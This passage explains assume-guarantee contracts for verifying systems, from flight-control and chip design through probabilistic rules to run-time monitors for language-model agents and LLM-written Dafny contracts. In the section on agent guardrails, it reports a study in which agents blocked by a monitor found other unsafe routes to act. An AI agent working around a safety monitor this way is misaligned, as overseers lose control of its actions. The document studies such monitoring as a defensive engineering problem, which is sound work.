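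Incer and colleagues built Pacti, an open-source tool that performs these calculations. Earlier tools such as AGREE and OCRA could check whether one contract refined another, but gave limited help with computing the contract of a whole system or of a missing component. Computing these contracts is hard mainly because the exact formulas grow longer with each operation and include variables inside the system. Pacti removes the internal variables, as in the step from m to t above, and returns a simpler contract. For a composition, the simpler contract may assume more or guarantee less than the exact one, so any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the simpler one.

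Taking this simplification too far makes the result useless. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses Pacti to trace a system failure to a component that broke its contract. It notes that a contract allowing every possible behaviour would be valid but pointless. Such a contract is true but too weak, like the promise that a shared counter never decreases.

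Pacti also rejects circular cases, in which each component's assumption depends on the other's output. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies the tool to early spacecraft and aircraft design, where engineers often have only ranges for each quantity. At that time Pacti handled only linear inequalities, such as limits on temperature or error, so it could not express a promise such as "every request eventually gets an answer". *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether designers may carry out the algebra's operations in any order or whether the theory favours a particular one.

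### A flight-control system with four computers

In practice, much of the effort goes into writing the contracts. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes using AGREE on a control system that NASA designed for a simulated transport aircraft. The system has four flight-control computers that check one another. Backes and colleagues translated English requirements into contracts for five kinds of component.

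| Component | Inputs | Outputs | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete flight-control system | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Flight-control computer | 11 | 22 | 9 |
| Output selection | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Input selection | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| Control laws | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many of these inputs and outputs contain several values. A single actuator output, for example, consists of 20 numbers.

One guarantee of the complete system is that the average of the four signals sent to an actuator stays within fixed limits, however many computers fail. A failed computer sends 0. If k computers still work, each multiplies its signal by 4/k to compensate. Suppose the normal upper limit is 10. With two computers working, each may send up to 20, and the average is at most (20 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 10. AGREE can prove this guarantee from the computers' contracts without analyzing the computers' internal designs. On a laptop, it proved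 the complete system's contract in 7 seconds and a single computer's contract in 115 seconds.

The components depend on each other, so AGREE avoids a circular proof by putting them in a fixed order and applying the same restriction as McMillan's rule.

Backes and colleagues found errors in the requirements at every stage. When they translated a rule for combining four sensor values, they found that it covered spreads below and above the tolerance but not equal to it. Later, AGREE found that the design for selecting sensor values violated its requirement. The requirement was to use a third source when two sensors disagreed, but in one case the design averaged the third source with whichever sensor agreed with it. Experts decided that the requirement was wrong, not the design.

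A third error was a conflict between two requirements for the factor by which a computer multiplies its signal. One set the factor to 0 if the actuator command had failed permanently, and the other set it to 1 if a data link had failed. Neither the people who wrote the requirements nor those who translated them had noticed that both failures could occur together. The experts resolved the conflict by giving the first requirement priority.

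The proofs covered less than NASA had originally asked for. One requirement was that the aircraft remain easy enough to fly after a failure, according to a rating scale that depends on pilots' judgment. Backes and colleagues could not express this in a contract, so they substituted precise properties such as the limit on the average signal. These are necessary for good handling, but an aircraft could satisfy them and still be hard to fly.

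### Contracts that no component, or every component, can satisfy

The conflict between 0 and 1 is one of the errors that can make a false proof succeed. If a component's guarantees contradict each other, an engineer can derive anything from them, including the safety of the whole system, even though nobody can build the component.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes a graduate course in which six teams of four students wrote contracts for the two parts of a microwave oven's software. The teams used AGREE to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six succeeded, but by Gacek and colleagues' count, only one team had written contracts that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining time to decrease during cooking, and to stay the same when the keypad was on and nobody was pressing a button.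 An oven can't meet both requirements if it is cooking with the keypad on and no button pressed.

AGREE already had a consistency check, but it missed the problem. That check asks whether the guarantees can all hold in some environment, and they can whenever the oven isn't cooking. The necessary question is whether the component can respond to every input that its assumption allows. A contract that passes this test is called realizable. Gacek and colleagues define it through viable states, from which a component can keep its guarantees forever:

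A state is viable exactly when, for every input the assumption allows in that state, some next state satisfies the guarantee and is also viable.

A contract is realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. The definition of viability refers to itself because a response that is acceptable now may leave the component with no acceptable response later. A program cannot examine an infinite future directly, so the tool searches for a number n such that components starting in a permitted state can respond for n steps, and any run of n valid steps can continue for one more. The method can fail to reach an answer, and the simplified version that Gacek and colleagues use for speed can reject a realizable contract, although they did not see this happen in their case studies. The tool found conflicts in four of the six student projects and ran out of time on one contract in each of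 the other two. It also found a conflict in the contract for a medical infusion pump, which required zero flow in certain modes and a possibly different rate during a serious alarm.

Engineers can repair such a conflict by giving one guarantee priority, as they did for the flight-control factor, or by adding an assumption that rules out the conflicting inputs. A new assumption is easy to write, but someone has to show that it holds. An assumption that excludes every input makes the contract vacuous.

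Suppose an engineer swaps the limits of the temperature sensor, so that it assumes t is above 50 and below −10. No temperature satisfies this, so A is empty and G ∪ ¬A contains every behaviour. A broken sensor would pass the check. Engineers can test for this in several ways:

- **Ask for an example.** The model checker looks for a run of the component in which the assumption holds. If there is none, the contract is vacuous for that component. The example should also include the situation the guarantee is about, such as a full queue or a failed computer.
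- **Replace the guarantee with "false".** No behaviour satisfies "false", so the check should fail. If it passes, no run of the component satisfies the assumption.
- **Break the component on purpose.** An engineer might add 5 degrees to every sensor reading and repeat the check. If it still passes, either the assumption excludes the runs that matter or the guarantee is too weak.

A complete proof offers some protection against impossible assumptions, because an engineer who tries to discharge one will normally fail. But the attempt will succeed if the other components' guarantees contradict each other, so it is worth testing contracts for realizability as well as for vacuous assumptions.

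### False passes in chip design

Even with good contracts, the way engineers run the checks can produce false results. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, describes such cases from their work at Oski Technology, Ikanos and NVIDIA. They consider McMillan's rule hard to apply to large designs because someone has to maintain an order for many properties. Engineers often use the circular rule without any side condition, which is simpler but unsound.

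One danger, familiar from components X and Y, is a loop with no delay. Suppose module A must keep signal f always on. Module B copies f to signal g within the same clock cycle, and must ensure that g is always on and that g is off whenever f is off. The check on A assumes both of B's properties, which together imply that f is on, so A passes whatever its circuits do. The check on B assumes that f is on, so B passes too. Tools warn engineers about circuits that form such a loop, but they did not detect this one because the properties helped to create it.

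Another danger is how tools treat dead ends, which are runs that cannot continue without violating an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a module A that sends packets to a module B through a queue with room for eight. A must never overfill the queue, and B must never report removing a packet from an empty queue. A four-bit counter tracks the number of packets.

Suppose B has a fault and reports a removal when the counter is at 0, which breaks its guarantee. The counter wraps around to 15, so in the next cycle the count is above 8 and A's guarantee appears to fail as well. The check on B assumes A's guarantee, so the run cannot continue. Some tools discard such runs and would report that B is correct. Under Abadi and Lamport's stronger form of contract, B is still at fault, because it broke its guarantee before its assumption failed. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the problem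 by rewriting A's guarantee as "when the count is exactly 8, A sends nothing". A count of 15 doesn't violate this rule, so the run can continue and the tool reports B's fault.

A check can also pass because of its wording. The 2009 version of SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing and checking hardware, changed the meaning of a common way to write "if a happens, b eventually happens", making the expression true of every design. Agarwal and colleagues were surprised to discover this, and found that tools usually gave no warning.

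Their most serious example is a simplified version of a deadlock in a real system. A master module sends read and write requests to a slave module, which returns the responses. Each module has a queue with room for two responses and handles them in order. The slave sends the first half of a read result, then two write responses, and then the second half of the read result. The first half and one write response fill the master's queue. The master can't accept the second write response until it has the complete read result, and the slave can't send the rest of that result until the master accepts the second write response, so both wait forever.

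The engineers wanted to prove that the master eventually accepts every write response and that the slave eventually completes every read result. Each module passes its check if the engineers assume the other module's property, so this simple method misses the deadlock. When Agarwal and colleagues applied McMillan's rule, the required checks correctly failed.

They also replaced "eventually" with deadlines, which turned both promises into safety properties. When the master's deadline was 8 clock cycles, the master passed only if the slave's deadline was at most 9 cycles, but the slave passed only if its deadline was at least 12. Other deadlines for the master gave similar results. At least one module always failed, so the simple method exposed the deadlock.

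## 2010 to 2026: components that are right only most of the time

Each module in that deadlock either met its deadline in every run or broke its contract. Many components cannot meet that standard. A radio link loses some messages, and a neural network misclassifies some images. If a contract requires the right answer every time, one error in a million breaks it, and an engineer can then conclude nothing about the parts of the system that depend on that component. A useful contract for such a component has to include a probability.

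### A rule with probabilities in it

In 2010, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues published the first fully automatic method for systems that mix random events with open choices, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. In their example, a controller that detects a certain signal should warn a device and then tell it to shut down, but the controller skips the warning with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, but fails 10% of the time without one. The combined system fails only if the controller skips the warning and the device then fails, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

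To get this result one component at a time, let A be the property that a warning comes before any shutdown, and let G be the property that the device never fails. The rule has the same shape as the earlier rule with one assumption:

- **Check on the controller:** in any environment, A holds with probability at least 0.8.
- **Check on the device:** whenever A holds with probability at least 0.8, G holds with probability at least 0.98.
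- **Conclusion:** when the two run together, G holds with probability at least 0.98.

The check on the device has to cover everything its environment might do. A strategy is a rule, possibly random, that settles every choice the model leaves open, such as which message the environment sends next. The model checker searches for a strategy that satisfies assumption A at least 80% of the time but makes the device fail more than 2% of the time. No such strategy exists, because at most 20% of runs have a shutdown without a warning, and the device fails in a tenth of those. A strategy that skips 20% of the warnings makes the device fail exactly 2% of the time, so 98% is the highest success rate that can be guaranteed. The search is a linear programming problem, and the time it takes grows polynomially with the size of the model.

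These contracts concern how often something happens across all runs, so a single skipped warning doesn't show that the controller has broken its contract. If the controller gives a warning 79% of the time instead of the required 80%, the device's contract guarantees nothing, although the true chance of failure rises only from 2% to 2.1%. It is therefore better to calculate how the failure rate depends on the warning rate. If the controller gives a warning with probability p, the device fails with probability at most 0.1 × (1 − p). An engineer who can accept a 1% failure rate needs p to be at least 0.9, and can then decide whether a controller that reliable is worth its cost.

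Sometimes the controller's promise depends on the device too. Suppose that the controller warns only devices that have passed a start-up test, and then only 90% of the time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have a rule for this, which they call circular. With invented figures, it works as follows:

1. In any environment, the device passes its start-up test with probability at least 0.95.
2. If the device does that, the controller gives a warning with probability at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.
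3. If the controller does that, the device fails with probability at most 0.1 × 0.145 = 0.0145.

The proof goes from the device to the controller and back to the device, but step 1 assumes nothing. It applies the rule with one assumption, then uses the conclusion in step 3. It therefore cannot handle cases like McMillan's processor, where two components each need the other's guarantee to establish their own.

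Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested their method on two protocols. One lets several processes reach agreement by tossing shared coins. The other, Zeroconf, lets a computer that joins a network choose its own address. The table shows four of their results. In the first two rows, the error is failing to agree by the fourth round. In the third row it is choosing an address already in use, and in the last it is missing a deadline.

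| Model | States | Whole system: time | Whole system: error | By component: time | By component: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, 3 processes | 150 million | 78,955 s | 0.052483 | 376 s | 0.052483 |
| Agreement, longer coin protocol | 2 billion | Out of memory | – | 472 s | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1.9 million | 592 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 108 s | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf with a deadline | 2.3 million | 128 s | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 431 s | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

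For the agreement protocol, splitting the system cut the checking time from 22 hours to about six minutes and gave the exact answer. For Zeroconf with eight probes, the answer was safe but about 9,500 times too pessimistic, because the assumption left out much of what makes errors rare. With a deadline, splitting took longer than checking the whole system.

In these experiments a person wrote the assumptions. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automated that step with the L* algorithm in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*. The original rules covered only safety properties. *Compositional probabilistic verification through multi-objective model checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) added liveness properties and averages, such as "the component eventually sends a request, and on average does so within 5 seconds". The rules for these properties require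 every component to keep taking steps forever, because a component that never gets to run can't meet a guarantee that it will eventually do something.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers rarely know a failure probability exactly. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the rules to two kinds of uncertainty.

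In one kind, each unknown probability has a single fixed value. The engineer checks each component for a range of values, and the conclusion holds for all values that every check covers. For example, if the controller skips the warning with probability at most 0.2, and a device without a warning fails with probability at most 0.1, the system fails at most 2% of the time. The circular rule keeps its three steps, each with its own range. Splitting the check can make the final range too narrow. In one of Mertens and colleagues' examples, the rule proves a guarantee for values of a parameter up to 0.1, while a direct calculation shows that it holds at least up to 1/9.

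Another proven rule is that if raising a parameter never makes a property less likely in either component, then under modest conditions it never makes the property less likely in the combined system. An engineer can then find the worst case by checking one end of the parameter's range.

In the other kind of uncertainty, a probability may change from step to step within limits, and a plausible version of the rule fails. Mertens and colleagues' counterexample amounts to a component that tosses a coin twice. The coin lands heads with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the bad outcome is heads followed by tails. Suppose an engineer checks the component assuming that the probability of heads, q, is unknown but the same for both tosses. The bad outcome then has probability q × (1 − q), which is at most 0.25.

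If a neighbour changes state between the tosses, the two tosses happen in different joint states of the combined model, and each state can have its own probability. The coin may land heads with probability 0.9 on the first toss and tails with probability 0.9 on the second. The bad outcome can then have probability 0.81, so the conclusion is false even though each component passed its check.

The remedy is to let the probability depend on everything that has happened so far, including in the component's own check. The component then fails a check that allows only 0.25. With this change, Mertens and colleagues prove both the rule with one assumption and the circular rule, provided that every mixture of two allowed probability distributions is also allowed.

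### Adding up the failures

All these rules need a mathematical model of each component, but for a neural network or a human inspector, an engineer may have only a failure rate. A cruder calculation still gives a limit on the whole system's failure rate, as long as the assumptions are not circular.

Put the components in an order such that each one's assumption follows from the guarantees of earlier components and from facts about the outside world. Suppose that all the guarantees together imply the top claim, which is what the engineer wants to know about the whole system. If the top claim is false in some run, at least one guarantee failed in that run. By the first-failure argument, with the order of the components in place of time, the first component to fail did so while its assumption held. Let fᵢ be the probability that component i does this. The probability that at least one of several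 events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

probability that the top claim fails ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. If an assumption about the outside world is also uncertain, the engineer adds the probability that it is false. The table shows what happens with 20 components that each break their contract in 1% of runs.

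| How the failures are related | Runs in which some component breaks its contract |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same run | 20% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% |
| All happen in the same runs | 1% |

The case in the bottom row can arise only if the components don't rely on one another. If one component's failure makes a second component's assumption false, the second component cannot also break its contract in that run.

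Proving independence would lower the limit only from 20% to 18.2%, which is hardly worth the effort. Reducing the individual failure rates helps far more. To keep the total within 1%, each of the 20 components may fail in at most 0.05% of runs. With 100 components at 1% each, the sum is 100%, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

Independence matters much more when one component is a backup for another. Kwiatkowska and colleagues have a separate rule for components that never interact. If each of two components works with probability 0.9, at least one works with probability 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. Without independence, the engineer can claim only 0.9, because both may fail together, as Ariane 5's identical primary and backup units did.

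The sum can also be far too pessimistic, since it counts every broken contract as a system failure. In the first example, the controller skips 20% of its warnings and a device that gets a warning never fails. The sum gives an upper limit of 20% on failures, but the true figure is 2%, because most devices shut down correctly even without a warning. The more detailed rule gives the correct figure because it accounts for how the device behaves when the controller skips a warning.

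When components rely on each other in a circle, the reasoning goes through time step by step, and each step adds the components' failure probabilities to the total. If two components each fail with probability 0.1% per step, the upper bound on the probability that either has failed is 20% after 100 steps and 100% after 500. A failure rate therefore needs a unit, because "fails 0.1% of the time" could mean per message, per flight or per year.

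### Why a measured rate may not carry over

In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' rule, the device's guarantee holds for every strategy its environment might follow, whereas a rate measured in a test is an average over the situations that happened to occur in that test.

Suppose a component reads the total from an invoice and gets it wrong on 0.5% of typed invoices and 10% of handwritten ones. In a test where 95% of the invoices are typed, its error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or just under 1%. In an office where 40% are handwritten, the same component has an error rate of 4.3%. Its assumption that the input is an invoice holds in both cases, but the contract "at most 1% errors on invoices" is true only for some mixes of typed and handwritten invoices.

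Other components can cause a shift of this kind. If a simple program correctly handles the easy invoices and passes on only the difficult ones, the next component receives a much harder mixture than the one in its test, and its error rate rises.

An engineer can add the mixture to the assumption ("at most 5% of invoices are handwritten"), but discharging that assumption requires a count over many invoices. Separate contracts for typed and handwritten invoices work for any mixture of the two, if no other difference between invoices matters. The engineer could also use the worst rate, 10%, which is safe but often useless.

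Confirming a small error rate also takes many tests. If a component passes 300 independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the engineer needs about 6,000 tests without an error, all run under conditions similar to those in which the component will work.

### A vision network on a taxiway

Mertens and colleagues list autonomous systems with neural networks among the successful applications of assume-guarantee reasoning. A well-known case is TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle, and a controller steers according to these estimates.

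Nobody can prove that the network correctly reads every image showing an aircraft two metres left of the line, because nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly those images. In *Assumption Generation for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore left the network out of the proof. They used models of the rest of the system to compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. Like the weakest assumption in the learning method described earlier, it forbids only outputs that could do harm.

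A much smaller model shows how this works. The taxiway has five lanes, numbered −2 to 2 from left to right, with grass on both sides. The network reports the aircraft's position as "left", "centre" or "right". The controller steers the aircraft one lane to the right after "left", one lane to the left after "right", and straight on after "centre".

The aircraft can reach the grass on the right only by moving right from lane 2, and it moves right only if the network reports "left". The same reasoning applies on the other side, so the weakest assumption is that the network never reports "left" in lane 2 or "right" in lane −2. All other errors are harmless by themselves. For example, if the network reports "left" in lane 1, the aircraft moves to lane 2, which is still on the taxiway. A test of the network's overall accuracy would count that error as heavily as one that puts the aircraft on the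 grass.

Engineers can check such an assumption statistically. Suppose the network makes one of the two dangerous errors in 0.1% of the images from the outer lanes, and an average trip includes ten such images. Adding the probabilities gives at most a 1% chance per trip of leaving the taxiway, even if the errors come in clusters.

The 0.1% figure has to apply to the images the network sees while it is guiding an aircraft. With an accurate network, this aircraft would hardly ever enter an outer lane, so if it is in one, the network has probably already been misreading images, perhaps because of glare or a wet surface. The same conditions are likely to affect the next image. Photographs taken while driving along the edge in good weather would make the network look safer than it is.

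The other way is to check the assumption while the aircraft is moving. A monitor can use only the network's reports, because the true position is what the network is there to estimate. In the small model, an aircraft that starts in the centre moves one lane right for every "left" and one lane left for every "right". The monitor tracks the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" reports, and stops the aircraft before it acts on any report that would take the difference beyond 2. Three reports of "left" at the start would trigger a stop.

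A real aircraft does not move this exactly. Wind and uneven tyres push it off course, which is why it needs a camera. A monitor that receives only the reports therefore has to allow for every position the aircraft might be in, and it will sometimes stop an aircraft that was in no danger. With the monitor, the safety proof holds whatever the network does, but the aircraft may not reach the runway.

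### Contracts for an agent's tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies monitors to language-model agents. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts by calling tools, such as a payment system or a database. The paper's framework, ContrAgent, monitors the interface between the agent and its tools, without trying to predict what the model will do.

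ContrAgent records each action and applies a fixed set of yes-or-no tests to it, such as whether the agent has called the refund tool, whether the amount is above a given number, whether the caller holds a certain permission, and whether the agent has used the tool a certain number of times. The tests don't use a language model. A contract combines them with temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually", and the software converts the contract's assumption and guarantee into finite automata that follow the session step by step.

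In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the assumption is that a policy service provides valid authorisation data. The guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. At each point in a session, the contract has one of three verdicts:

- **Idle:** the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **Fail:** the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
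- **Active:** neither has failed beyond repair.

The refund limit is a safety property, so ContrAgent can block a call that exceeds it before any money moves. A rule such as "after every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation" is a liveness property, so ContrAgent has no call to block and can record a failure only when the session ends.

The same contracts can also be used to check recorded sessions. Xiao and colleagues prove that live and recorded checks agree on safety guarantees if the assumption holds for the whole session, but they can disagree if it doesn't. Suppose the agent pays too much, and ten minutes later the policy service breaks the assumption by sending invalid data. A live check would have blocked the payment, because the assumption had not yet failed. A check of the full recording would not count the overpayment as a violation, because the assumption failed at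 some point in the session. Abadi and Lamport's stronger form of contract would count it, because it holds a component responsible for failing before its environment does.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks, with checks on both live and recorded sessions. Its results were competitive with those of language models acting as judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails, and its live checks took orders of magnitude less time per call. ContrAgent always gives the same verdict on the same session, even when the contract contains a mistake. If someone types a refund limit of 5,000 instead of 500, it will enforce 5,000 every time.

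Blocking an agent's unsafe actions does not ensure that it completes its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. The review found that run-time monitoring was the most mature enforcement method, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of work. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

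An agent that does nothing would satisfy every safety guarantee, so a low completion rate is not surprising in itself. The search for other routes is a bigger problem for anyone who adds up failure rates, because it means the monitor changes the agent's behaviour, and a rate measured before the monitor was added may no longer apply. However, the figures come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their nine main findings.

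### Three layers, and several agents

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single guardrail can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and not disturb anyone who is resting.

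The user layer checks the robot's plan before the robot has observed anything, and rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer checks the current state of the building. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movements from moment to moment. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

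Suppose that each of three layers meets its guarantee 99% of the time when the layers before it have met theirs. By the chain rule of probability, all three guarantees hold with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%. The layers need not be independent, because each 99% figure already takes the earlier layers into account. If the engineer knows only that each guarantee holds in 99% of all runs, the additive limit shows that all three hold in at least 97% of runs. If each guarantee held in only 60% of runs, the additive limit would guarantee nothing, because the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 100%.

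The word "required" in the title is open to objection, because a single monitor running throughout a task could receive the plan, the sensor data and the robot's movements as each becomes available. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor would contain the three stages. That is reasonable, but the claim is then about when to check, and engineers can still build one component or three. It is also unclear what the functional layer would do in an agent that handles refunds, which has no motors.

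The operational layer also relies on an accurate picture of the building, which the user layer can't guarantee because it finishes before the robot observes anything. If the sensors or the room records are wrong 2% of the time, the engineer has to include that error separately, and the additive limit falls from 97% to 95%.

The empirical evidence is at best suggestive. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%), which fits the view that language filters miss dangers in the outside world. They acknowledge that this does not prove their structural argument. They also have no settled method for estimating the probabilities from real sessions, in which one step affects the next and conditions change over time.

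They leave the extension to several agents as an open problem. Xiao and colleagues likewise call their contracts a first step towards composition. For example, one agent might approve refunds on the assumption that a second has checked the customer's identity, while the second checks identities only for refunds it assumes the first has found valid. A monitor on each agent's tool calls can enforce that agent's own contract, but someone still has to show that one of the two checks happens first.

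## 2023 to 2026: language models that write contracts and proofs

People wrote most of the contracts described so far, and the work was slow. The seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C code (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*). Language models can now write both contracts and proofs. But a model's contracts may not fit together even when each one is reasonable for its own function, and in 2025 models did very badly at making them fit.

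### How Dafny checks one function at a time

Dafny is a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. Programmers write a contract at the top of each function. A "requires" clause gives the precondition and an "ensures" clause gives the postcondition. Other clauses list the memory that the function may read or change. The verifier then takes each function separately:

1. It assumes the function's precondition.
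2. It works through the body. Wherever the body calls another function, the verifier has to prove that function's precondition from what it knows at that point. It may then assume the other function's postcondition, but it doesn't look at the other function's code.
3. It proves the postcondition at every point where the function can return.

The verifier turns each step into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. (Dafny makes an exception for purely mathematical functions, whose definitions callers can see.)

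Each call discharges an assumption, as in the rule with one assumption. Recursion makes the reasoning circular, because a function that calls itself relies on the contract that the verifier is still checking. Suppose a function's contract specifies that it returns 7, and its whole body is a call to itself. If the inner call returns 7, so does the outer one, and the check passes even though the function never returns. Dafny therefore requires a "decreases" clause, which names a quantity that must shrink with every recursive call and can't shrink forever. This gives the calls a well-founded order, like the one in McMillan's rule, and also works for two functions that call each other.

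The solver often needs more help from the user. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists assertions, loop invariants and decreases clauses among the annotations that users have to add when the verifier fails on its own. It points out that most developers have never learned the logic behind these annotations, and proposes a tool that uses a language model to add them automatically.

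### Contracts that fail at the joins

In DafnyBench, an early test of this skill, a model must restore the assertions and loop invariants removed from Dafny programs. A model can solve most of the tasks by looking at a single function. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of programs whose functions depend on one another.

Xu and colleagues took functions from programming exercises and chained them so that each function's output became the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, translated the resulting Python programs into Dafny piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections based on the verifier's error messages. This produced complete proofs for 564 of 1,200 programs. The researchers kept 300 of these, each with two to five functions, and deleted the contract at the top of every function. They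 then asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to write the contracts again.

On single-function benchmarks, models had produced programs that passed the verifier 58% to 68% of the time. The conference version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that the best model succeeded on only 2% of the chains, given eight attempts at each, and that most models stayed below 1%. This version also includes 100 programs with branching patterns of calls, which were no easier.

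Errors in separate functions would not explain so large a drop. If a model had a 60% chance of getting each function right, independently of the others, it would succeed on 22% of chains with three functions and 8% of chains with five. Part of the difference may come from harder material, because Xu and colleagues chose functions with complicated control flow. However, the failures also had a pattern. The preprint sorts 900 of them into types:

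| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One function's contract does not support the next | 39.2% | A postcondition omits a fact that the next function needs |
| The annotations contradict the code or each other | 21.7% | A model asserted that 0 ≥ 1 |
| An argument by induction breaks down | 14.1% | A loop does not preserve its supposed invariant |
| Other, including syntax errors and timeouts | 25.0% | – |

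In an example of the most common type, a function called digitSum adds up the digits of a number, and its result is passed to a function that requires an input of at least 0. The program works because a sum of digits is never negative, but the model left "the result is at least 0" out of digitSum's postcondition. The verifier relies only on digitSum's contract when it checks the next call, and that contract allows negative results such as −5, so it rejects the program.

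Checking digitSum more carefully would not reveal the omission, because its code is correct and its contract is true. The contract is too weak only for proving something about another component, as "x never decreases" was for the shared counter.

In the preprint, Xu and colleagues suggest that the architecture of language models may explain the poor results. The way they built the benchmark gives a reason to doubt this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote working contracts for all 300 programs when it could respond to the verifier's errors, but when it was tested on the benchmark, it restored only 3.3% of them in eight separate attempts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the construction process could discard programs the model failed on. Still, it suggests that feedback from the verifier matters a great deal.

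*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports a similar effect in Lean, a language and checker for mathematical proofs. On a small set of programming tasks, the same model solved 46.2% when it repaired its proofs directly and 69.2% when software split each proof into smaller goals and guided the repairs. The DafnyCOMP scores are best read as showing what models from 2024 and 2025 could do when they had to get every contract right in one attempt.

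### Letting a solver correct the contracts

Most existing software has no written contracts. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system that tries to recover them. Language-model agents propose a contract for each function, and a bounded model checker tests it. The checker examines every possible run up to a fixed length and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation.

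Their main example is a function, read_u32, that reads four bytes of memory starting at an address p. It doesn't check whether those four bytes belong to the program, and nothing in the code states that they must. BMC-Agent works out the missing precondition as follows:

1. An agent proposes that p must not be null, meaning that it must point somewhere.
2. The model checker finds a counterexample, in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes.
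3. The system checks whether any caller in the program could produce this situation. None can, so it does not report a bug.
4. An agent proposes a stricter precondition, that four bytes are readable from p onwards.
5. The model checker finds no violation under the new precondition. Every caller now has to meet it.

One caller reads a data packet of a stated length. It checks that the length is at least 8, reads a number, n, from the packet, and checks that 8 + 4n is no greater than the length. It then reads n four-byte entries, starting at byte 8 (counting from 0). The last entry ends at byte 4n + 7, which is inside the packet, so every call to read_u32 meets the precondition. The model checker can establish this without examining read_u32 again.

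As with the learned assumptions of the 2000s, counterexamples gradually correct a first guess. But an agent that tightens a contract whenever a check fails could hide real bugs, or even produce a vacuous contract.

Sun and colleagues therefore set conditions for accepting a new clause. It must rule out the current counterexample, still allow some input, and not remove other counterexamples that might be genuine. It must also be a clause that no caller in the program can violate. They prove that this last condition is enough to preserve every counterexample that a known caller and the real code could produce. The software uses a solver to check the callers, but it does not enforce the rule about other counterexamples, since the checker may never have listed them all. In one experiment, the software rejected 95 tightened contracts over 611 rounds of repair.

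The protection covers only callers whose code the system can analyze. Because read_u32 is public, another program could call it with an address that has only two readable bytes left. The precondition has been proved for callers within the original program, but it remains an assumption for outside callers. Whether a violation counts as a bug in read_u32 depends on what its developers meant to guarantee.

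On the core of VibeOS, an operating system written largely with the help of language models, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible bugs, and human reviewers confirmed 21, about half. FM-Agent, an earlier system that uses a language model for the checking as well, reported 120, and reviewers confirmed 20, or one in six. But FM-Agent found six bugs of a kind that BMC-Agent missed, such as a sound driver that reported success after part of the job had failed. BMC-Agent's model checker looked mainly for errors in memory use and arithmetic, and the driver contained neither. Sun and colleagues estimate that the language-model calls for 600 functions cost about $90, or 15 cents per function.

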